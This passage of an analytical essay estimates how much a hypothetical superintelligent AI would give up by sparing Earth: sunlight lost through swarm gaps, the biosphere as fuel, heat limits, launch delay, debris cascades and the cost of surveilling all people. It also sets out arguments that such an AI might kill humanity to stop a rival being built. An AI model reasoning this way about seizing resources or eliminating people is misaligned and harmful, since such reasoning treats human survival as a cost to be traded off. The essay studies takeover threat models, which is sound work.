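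| The light that leaves through a gap at Mercury's distance | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| All the Sun's light | all of it | 10⁻²⁰ |
| One year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

An AI that wanted the whole reachable universe would care almost entirely about how much keeping Earth habitable delayed its expansion. It would lose as much by giving up all the Sun's light as by launching its probes about two milliseconds late. Keeping the Sun would cost $160 billion and replacing it with lamps would cost $18, but that difference wouldn't matter to such an AI unless one of the options delayed the launch.

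An AI whose goals stopped at the edge of the solar system would lose a year of sunlight for each year of delay. The Sun has about five billion years of stable life left, so this is, by coincidence, nearly the same fraction as the share of galaxies lost to a year's delay. For this AI, the loss from delay would be small beside its other losses, since the light wasted through a simple gap at Mercury's distance would equal 70,000 years of delay.

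One reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that if saving Earth meant giving up a single galaxy, that would be only about a billionth of the reachable universe but also a hundred billion stars, and an AI might have plenty of uses for them. By Ord's count, a delay of about four months loses one galaxy. Greenblatt replied that by caring slightly he means being willing to give up a tiny share of one's resources, however large the total. If an AI cares in that way, the fractions in the table are the right thing to look at. If it instead compares Earth directly with what it could do with a galaxy, the fractions are not very reassuring.

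### Impatience and races

Greenblatt allows for cases in which a short delay would cost much more, such as when the AI is impatient. If it valued each year 1% less than the one before, a fairly ordinary rate in human economics, a month's delay would cost it about 0.08% of everything it wanted, or $140 million on Arnault's scale. That is more than 50 million times the loss from receding galaxies. The galaxies would not be this AI's reason to hurry, because it would take millions of years to reach nearly all of them, and by then they would be worth almost nothing to it.

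The other case is a race. In *Space races* (2018), Anders Sandberg considers two groups that set out at the same time to claim as much of the universe as they can. The group with more resources can send probes of the same mass faster and arrive first everywhere. If sparing Earth left an AI with half its rival's resources, it could lose nearly all the galaxies instead of a billionth of them. The advantage disappears once both sides launch at the highest speed probes can survive. Sandberg also assumes that nobody can take a galaxy from whoever claims it first, which makes being early more valuable.

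So the small fractions apply only to a patient AI that has no serious rival, or that has made a deal with its rivals.

### The biosphere as fuel

If the AI spared Earth, the first thing it would go without is fuel. Soares estimated this from memory at about ten days of sunlight, a figure that is easy to check.

Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, most of it in land plants. Burning dry plant matter releases about 37 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, so burning all living things would release about 2 × 10²² joules, or 40 megajoules per square metre of Earth's surface. An average square metre of the surface receives about 16 megajoules of sunlight per day. The biosphere therefore holds about as much energy as two and a half days of sunlight, a quarter of Soares's figure.

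His figure is closer for land alone, where it comes to about a week, and too low for dense tropical forest, which holds about a month's worth. Including the dead plant matter in the soil, roughly another 1,500 billion tonnes of carbon, raises the average for the whole planet to about nine days. The carbon totals are rough, and the energy needed to gather and dry everything would shorten all of these times.

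The living part would power today's civilisation for about 32 years, so it could matter to an AI short of energy. An industry sixty times larger would use it up in about half a year. Saving that whole half-year would gain the AI 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable universe, or $16, but only if its machinery would otherwise sit idle for lack of power and it had nothing better to burn. The world's proven reserves of coal, oil and gas hold about twice as much energy, already concentrated in deposits. Seawater's deuterium holds hundreds of millions of times more, so an AI with working fusion reactors would have no use for forests as fuel.

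### How much industry Earth can cool

An AI with fusion would have plenty of energy but would soon have trouble getting rid of its heat. It could add at most about 2.4 watts of heat per square metre, the same as 1% more sunlight, and keep the climate roughly as it is. Over Earth's whole surface that is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, about sixty times what humanity uses now. This limit applies to fusion, fission, fuel and power beamed from space. Solar panels add little heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of the light anyway.

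An AI that did not care about the climate could run the planet far hotter. Radiators at 1,000 kelvin over Earth's entire surface could shed 2.9 × 10¹⁹ watts. They would have to stand above the steam from the oceans, which would otherwise trap the heat. The oceans, which are the coolant in the If Anyone Builds It supplement, could absorb about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules as they warmed and boiled away. That is about as much energy as the Sun emits in ten seconds, or as much heat as the radiators would shed in four years.

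| Where | Industrial power (watts) | Compared with humanity today |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, with its climate kept | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 60 |
| Earth, on the brink of a runaway greenhouse | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 600 |
| Mercury, with radiators at 1,000 kelvin | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 210,000 |
| Earth, with radiators at 1,000 kelvin | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 million |

Mercury has no climate to protect. It is much smaller than Earth but so much closer to the Sun that it catches almost exactly as much sunlight, 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. It could cool about 3,500 times as much industry as Earth could while staying habitable, and a seventh as much as Earth could if it were not kept habitable. Half of Mercury's mass would be enough to build Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors, and a given amount of energy lifts seven times as much rock off Mercury as off Earth.

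Starting work on Mercury wouldn't strain Earth's climate. Suppose the AI used 1% of its 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts for launches and a tenth of that reached the cargo. It could then send 19 tonnes away from Earth every second. If Armstrong and Sandberg's first square kilometre of solar panels weighed as much as the same area of their mirrors, launching it would take less than four minutes. The trip takes a few months, but an AI that meant to ruin Earth would also have to make it if it wanted Mercury's matter.

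### From heat to delay

Earth's heat limit would slow the AI only if its industry grew more slowly in space than on the ground. To get from the power of a habitable Earth to the Sun's full output, industry has to double about 38 times. An AI willing to ruin Earth could do the first 15 of those doublings on the planet, but it would have to do the other 24 or so in space as well. Sparing Earth would move the 15 doublings into space, which gives

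delay ≈ 15 × (doubling time in space − doubling time on Earth).

In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the power available doubles about every six and a half months. At that pace, sparing Earth would delay the AI by only eight years, even if it could otherwise grow instantly on a ruined Earth. That delay would lose it 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ of the reachable universe, worth about $245. This is slightly more than the billionth that Greenblatt thinks unlikely, but the actual delay would be shorter because growth can't be instant. If industry doubled every month in space and every three weeks on Earth, the delay would be between four and five months, or about $12. For Greenblatt's guess of less than a month to be right, the doubling times in space and on Earth would have to be within about two days of each other. That seems plausible if a superintelligence can double its industry in a matter of days, but doubtful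 if doubling takes months.

These doubling times are guesses. Nobody has built a factory in space that makes more factories, and growth on a ruined Earth might well be slower, since the machines would have to survive the heat. The assumption that they could stand 1,000 kelvin is also a guess, and a generous one. If they could stand only 400 kelvin, a ruined Earth would be worth about nine doublings instead of 15. The areas, masses and sunlight are well known by comparison.

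The formula probably overstates the delay for two reasons. The AI wouldn't have to wait until it reached Earth's limit before it started growing in space, so the two could overlap. The limit also applies to heat that continues for years. At the rate the upper ocean would warm under a swarm's infrared, ten times the limit for six months would warm it by a little over 1 °C, and that would save the AI three of the 15 doublings. (Farmers would notice, but most of them would survive it.)

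Launching the probes from a ruined Earth, without building a swarm, would hardly help. Supplying the energy for Armstrong and Sandberg's fleet of fusion-powered probes would take about 3,000 years at 2.9 × 10¹⁹ watts. They suggest that aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there could cut the energy by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, which would shorten the time to between 3 and 30 years. But an AI that doubled its industry every month would finish the remaining 24 doublings in two years, so it would do better to build the swarm.

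Some of the delay might overlap with time the AI would want to spend anyway. Ord points out that waiting a year is worthwhile if it makes spacecraft faster by even one part in 5 billion. Since the volume within reach grows with the cube of the speed, one part in 16.5 billion would be enough. For a race over a billion light years, Sandberg finds that a gain of about one part in a billion is worth a year's wait. Ord's *The precipice* (2020) therefore advises humanity against a "grand strategy of haste". An AI might likewise spend years perfecting its probes before launching any. If that work needed mostly thought and a modest amount of computing, slower factories on a habitable Earth would not hold it up. If it needed all the computers the AI could cool, none of the delay would overlap with it.

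## Upkeep and the total under different assumptions

The figures for light, matter and delay assume a swarm that works perfectly. In practice collectors would break, and Earth would need its gap and its heat shade for the Sun's remaining five billion years of stable life. An AI would do most of the upkeep anyway, because a neglected swarm destroys itself, but sparing Earth would add some tasks.

### Failed collectors

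A collector that stops responding can't turn edge-on when it crosses the gap. If 1% of the swarm failed while facing the Sun, they would block about 1% of Earth's sunlight, roughly the most that today's farms and forests could tolerate. If they were tumbling, they would block about half as much.

If a collector lasts thirty years on average, about as long as a rooftop solar panel, roughly 3% would fail each year, and the AI would have to remove each dead one within four months to stay under the 1% limit. If it stopped clearing them, Earth would lose between 6% and 11% of its light within two to four years, and climate models show Earth freezing over somewhere in that range.

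The infrared shade near Earth would need replacing too. The lightest version weighs about 2 × 10¹⁷ kg, so if it lasted thirty years, the AI would have to replace 200,000 tonnes a second. If each kilogram took 100 megajoules to recycle and put back, including waste, this would use 2 × 10¹⁶ watts, or 5.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the Sun's output. That is about an eighth of the sunlight Earth receives. The AI would also want a spare shade, because the upper ocean would warm by about 0.1 °C for every day without one.

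Recycling would lose some material. Lacki points out that repair and waste collection are probably never perfect, and that sunlight blows the smallest grains out of the solar system. If the AI lost 1% of the shade's material each time it replaced the shade, it would use up about 6% of Earth's mass in five billion years, more than the mass of a whole swarm of heavy mirrors.

The swarm would lose material much faster. If 1% were again lost each time, replacing heavy mirrors every thirty years would use up all the rocky bodies except Earth in about 100,000 years. To make that rock last as long as the Sun, the AI could lose no more than one part in five million per replacement. A thin-film swarm could be recycled far less carefully, and the giant planets could supply replacement material for much longer. But an AI that recycled badly would eventually run short of rock even if it wanted only energy,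 and Earth's matter would then become useful to it.

### Collisions and debris

Dead collectors can also hit working ones. Each collision throws out fragments that break other collectors, which creates more fragments. Engineers already worry about this kind of collisional cascade among satellites in Earth orbit.

Lacki worked out how fast this would happen in a full swarm of unsteered collectors on random orbits at Earth's distance from the Sun. At the starting rate, the average collector would have a collision within about two months, but the cascade would wreck the swarm in a little over two days. Two collectors that collide at tens of kilometres per second burst into fragments too small to shatter a third. But those fragments gouge craters in other collectors, throwing out larger pieces that can. By his formulas, at Mercury's distance the average collector would have a collision within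 about two weeks at the starting rate, and the cascade would take about six hours.

These times assume that an impact at about 320 metres per second can shatter a collector, which would make collectors slightly tougher than present-day satellites. A stronger material would slow the cascade but not prevent it. Lacki estimates that anything held together by chemical bonds can withstand impacts of at most around 11 km per second, and collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun travel at 48 km per second. However, his model is based on experiments with solid targets. An impact might only make a small hole in a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, so a very light swarm could last longer than he estimates.

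For Earth, the main danger from a cascade is dust. If a swarm of iron mirrors half a millimetre thick were ground into grains a thousandth of a millimetre in radius, the dust could cover the sphere several hundred times over. Dust from even the thin film with struts would block about 90% of the sunlight. Sunlight would push the dust away, but only gradually. If each bit of light pushed only once, the film's dust would take about a year to clear and the heavy mirrors' dust about two centuries.

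The dust would give off the Sun's heat as infrared, so an unshaded Earth would be dark but not deeply frozen, just as it would be inside a swarm with no gap. Earth would freeze if the infrared shade were still in place, and the forests would die with or without it.

An AI that kept its swarm in working order would avoid all this. If it also wanted the swarm to survive a lapse in steering, it could use Lacki's nested rings and tilt each one almost the same way as its neighbours, so that the first collisions would be slow. Even slow collisions would pass motion from ring to ring until the orbits were random, perhaps after tens of collision times. Lacki suggests leaving wide gaps between groups of rings to keep the disruption from spreading.

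Lacki (2026), in *Dust to Dust*, calls McInnes's hovering collectors an elegant solution to the problem of crossing orbits, but adds that worn reflective surfaces or faulty steering might upset their balance. The Sun's slow brightening would also upset it, and he estimated earlier that this would blow the collectors out of the solar system within about 100,000 years unless they adjusted.

Collectors in a second layer near Earth would be in less danger. They would orbit the Sun with the planet, so any collisions between them would happen at a few hundred metres per second, close to the speed at which Lacki expects a satellite to shatter.

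### The pull of the planets

The planets' gravity pulls neat rings out of order. Jupiter has the strongest effect over most of the solar system. A circular orbit tilted by more than about 39° to Jupiter's orbit slowly becomes longer and less tilted, then changes back. The stretched orbits cut through the rest of the swarm. The process takes about 150,000 years at Earth's distance from the Sun. By Lacki's formula, it would take about 600,000 years at Mercury's distance, where Venus pulls about as hard as Jupiter.

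He raises the possibility that swarm builders would get rid of their planets for this reason. Throwing Jupiter out of the solar system would take decades of the Sun's output, but pulling Earth apart would take only about a week's worth. This might give an AI one more reason to remove Earth, but a weak one, because Earth would need about 1.4 million years to upset a swarm at Mercury's distance. Heavy mirrors could also cancel Earth's pull with less than a thousandth of the push they get from sunlight. Since the mirrors already have to tilt to send their light to a power station, the steering would require almost nothing extra.

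Removing the other planets would also change Earth's orbit. Eccentricity, a measure of how oval an orbit is, is zero for a circle and about 0.017 for Earth today. Lacki estimates that Jupiter alone makes Earth's eccentricity swing by about 0.01 over roughly 100,000 years. The actual range is about 0.06, because all the planets contribute.

These swings hardly affect the yearly total of sunlight. At an eccentricity of 0.06, Earth would get about 0.2% more than on a circular orbit. The seasons would change more, because sunlight would be 27% stronger at the nearest point of the orbit than at the farthest, compared with 7% now. An Earth with no other planets around it would keep nearly the same orbit indefinitely. If the AI took only Jupiter, the remaining planets would settle into different cycles, which would take a simulation to predict.

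It also matters where the AI puts the material. If it moved all of Jupiter inside Earth's orbit, the extra pull would bring Earth about 0.1% closer to the Sun. Earth would get 0.2% more light and the year would be about 17 hours shorter, which farms could cope with. Taking the Moon would be riskier, because it steadies the tilt of Earth's axis. Without it, the seasons could become much more extreme over millions of years. Leaving the Moon as well would add only 1.2% to the mass the AI gives up by leaving Earth.

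### Watching eight billion people

Soares gives a reason an AI might kill people that is unrelated to sunlight or rock. People who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first even if people alone were not. He expects that killing everyone would be easier than building everything to withstand a future rival, or than monitoring people effectively while they tried to defeat the monitoring.

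In a LessWrong discussion of the argument, one reader doubted that the AI would need to stop people from building computers, because it would have far more computing power than Earth could supply and could easily defeat any AI they trained.

Another reader accepted that the AI would have vastly more resources than people, but was less sure how much that would matter in a fight between minds. A hundred soldiers would pose almost no threat to an army of a billion, but a smaller AI might pose a more serious one to an AI with a trillion times its computing power. In a note added nine days later, the same reader thought the smaller AI was unlikely to threaten the larger one's existence. The argument required only that the threat use up notably more of the larger AI's resources than killing everyone would. The reader found that amount confusing to estimate and thought it might be many orders of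 magnitude higher.

A third reader proposed giving each person many small, superintelligent police drones that would watch continuously and block any dangerous act, along with controls built into every computer. People could otherwise live as they liked, in great wealth. This reader thought the material needed would be a tiny portion of the solar system's resources.

The claim about resources holds up even if watching one person takes a full rack of 2025 AI computers, which draws 120 kilowatts. Eight billion racks would use 9.6 × 10¹⁴ watts, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹² of the Sun's output. The same share of Arnault's fortune would be 43 cents. Watching everyone would take as much power as Earth receives in sunlight only if the AI used about 180 racks per person.

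Heat is a tighter limit than power. Earth can take about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts of extra heat without much change in its climate, and one rack per person would use 80% of that. An AI still confined to Earth would have almost no room left for its own industry, so it would probably watch chip factories and data centres instead of individuals. Later it could move most of the computers into space.

The reply to the drone idea questioned whether drones could contain people for 10³⁶ years, the figure its writer remembered for how long life could last in this universe. That seemed long enough for a mathematical genius to work out the basics of a human-level AI in his head, share them and find somewhere to run it that the drones weren't watching.

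If there were one chance in 2.2 billion that people would build a rival that took everything, the AI's expected loss would equal the share of the Sun's light that falls on Earth. At one chance in a million, the expected loss would be $170,000 on Arnault's scale. To keep the total risk below one in 2.2 billion for five billion years, the AI would have to hold the yearly risk below about 10⁻¹⁹, and nobody could show that any guard system was that reliable.

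However, the AI would have much less to lose once its probes had left. A rival that then seized the solar system would gain about 10⁻²⁰ of the starlight in the reachable universe, and would be too late to overtake the probes. The exception would be a weapon that could destroy the universe itself. The reader who suggested the drones had in mind vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light. For an AI that wants the galaxies, people are most dangerous in the early years, when it is also weakest and has the least computing power to spare for watching them.

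### The options side by side

The table lists seven ways to spare Earth or its people. Any swarm is assumed to be at Mercury's distance from the Sun. The derivations are in "The gap a swarm must leave for Earth", "The swarm's waste heat", "Earth's mass against the rest of the solar system", and "If the Sun itself is taken apart".

| Arrangement | Energy given up | Matter given up | Measured against | Assumption that matters most |
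|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner swarm with a second layer at 0.99 AU and an infrared shade | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.4% | Sun's output; heavy elements outside the Sun | The AI has little use for more matter |
| Inner swarm with a shade but no second layer | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4% | The same | The swarm's distance from the Sun |
| Permanent empty band | 0.74% | 1.4% | The same | Collectors can hover outside the band |
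| AI short of rock, with a second layer and a shade | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 50% | Sun's output; rocky bodies | The AI can't yet mine the giant planets |
| Dismantled Sun, Earth lit by lamps | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.02% | Sun's mass; all heavy elements, including the Sun's | A lamp-lit Earth counts as spared |
| Sun left intact for Earth's sake | 94% | 99% | Energy from fusing the whole Sun; all heavy elements, including the Sun's | The AI can't wait five billion years for the rest |
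| People moved to habitats | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Sun's output; rocky bodies | Keeping people alive is enough |

In the first five rows, the only matter the AI gives up is Earth. The shade and the second layer would together weigh less than a thousandth as much as the swarm, too little to change any of the figures. In the row for the intact Sun, the AI also gives up the Sun's heavy elements, which total thousands of times Earth's mass.

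The table leaves out delay, which "Delay as a cost" measures as the share of the reachable universe lost. A month's delay would lose 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable universe, and eight years would lose 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. Any of the arrangements, including the habitats, could cause a delay.

### Why the shares don't add up

With a second layer, the light that escapes is 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ of the Sun's output. Repairing the shade takes another 5.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of that output, and watching everyone takes 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The total is just under 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, or about $350 on Arnault's scale, and nearly all of it is escaped light.

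To combine the loss of 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ of the energy and 1.4% of the matter into one total, we need to know how much the AI values each. Simply adding them to get 1.4% would be like saying that someone who loses 1% of their salary and 1% of their garden has lost 2% overall.

For one kind of AI there is a formula. Suppose it wants to do as much computing as possible, at the best efficiency physics allows. The amount of computing is then proportional to its power divided by its temperature. The temperature is proportional to the fourth root of the power divided by the area of its radiators. So

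computing ∝ power^(3/4) × area^(1/4),

and if the AI spreads all its matter into radiators of a fixed thickness, small losses combine as

share of computing lost ≈ ¾ × share of energy lost + ¼ × share of matter lost.

This agrees with Wright's result that doubling the computing takes 16 times as much matter. With a second layer, the AI would lose about 0.35% of its computing, nearly all because of Earth's matter. With an empty band, it would lose about 0.9%, more than half because of the light.

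AIs with other goals would need different weights. One that wanted only power would count the energy in full and ignore the matter, and one that wanted only to store data would do the reverse. An AI that wanted every galaxy it could reach would give both almost no weight and count only the delay.

### Which assumptions move the result most

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and holds the others fixed. A move of two powers of ten makes the share a hundred times larger or smaller.

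| Assumption changed | From | To | Powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI counts as the total for Earth's sunlight | The Sun's output: 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Starlight in the reachable universe: 4 × 10⁻³⁰ | 20 |
| How an AI that wants the Sun as fuel spares Earth | Lamps: 10⁻¹⁰ | Leaving the Sun intact: 94% | 10 |
| What an AI short of rock preserves | Earth: 50% | People in habitats: 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 |
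| What the AI is short of | Energy: 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | Rock: 50% | 8 |
| The AI's patience, for a month's delay | Patient: 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Values each year 1% less than the last: 0.08% | 8 |
| Whether there is a second layer | Yes: 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | No: 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 |
| What an AI short of energy preserves | A sunlit planet: 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | People fed from lamp-lit farms: 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.5 |
| Length of the delay | A week: 3.5 × 10⁻¹² | Thirty years: 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 |
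| The swarm's distance from the Sun, with no second layer | 0.1 AU: 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.72 AU: 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 |
| The kind of opening, with no second layer | Moving gap: 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | Empty band: 0.74% | 2.7 |
| Which planets an AI short of rock can mine | Rocky ones: 50% | Giant planets too: 1.4% | 1.6 |
| How much of the lamps' fusion energy reaches Earth as light | All of it: 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | A fifth: 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.7 |
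| How much sunlight Earth needs | Today's amount: 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10% more: 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.04 |

The order of the rows depends partly on the values chosen for the ends of each range. For example, an AI that valued each year only 0.1% less than the last would move the result by nearly seven powers of ten instead of eight. But the gap between the fifth and sixth rows is too wide for that sort of change to close. The top five rows all depend on what the AI wants, although the shortage of rock also depends on how far its mining has progressed. An engineer could settle most of the middle rows. Climate scientists have studied the question in the bottom row for decades, and their full range of answers changes the result less than any other row does.

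The table leaves out two assumptions because nobody has a sensible range for them. One is how well the AI recycles. This could change whether the AI is short of energy or of rock, and so change the result by the same eight powers of ten. The other is the chance that people build a successful rival. If its plausible values ran from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the AI's expected loss would vary by six powers of ten, and this assumption would come sixth in the table, above the second layer.
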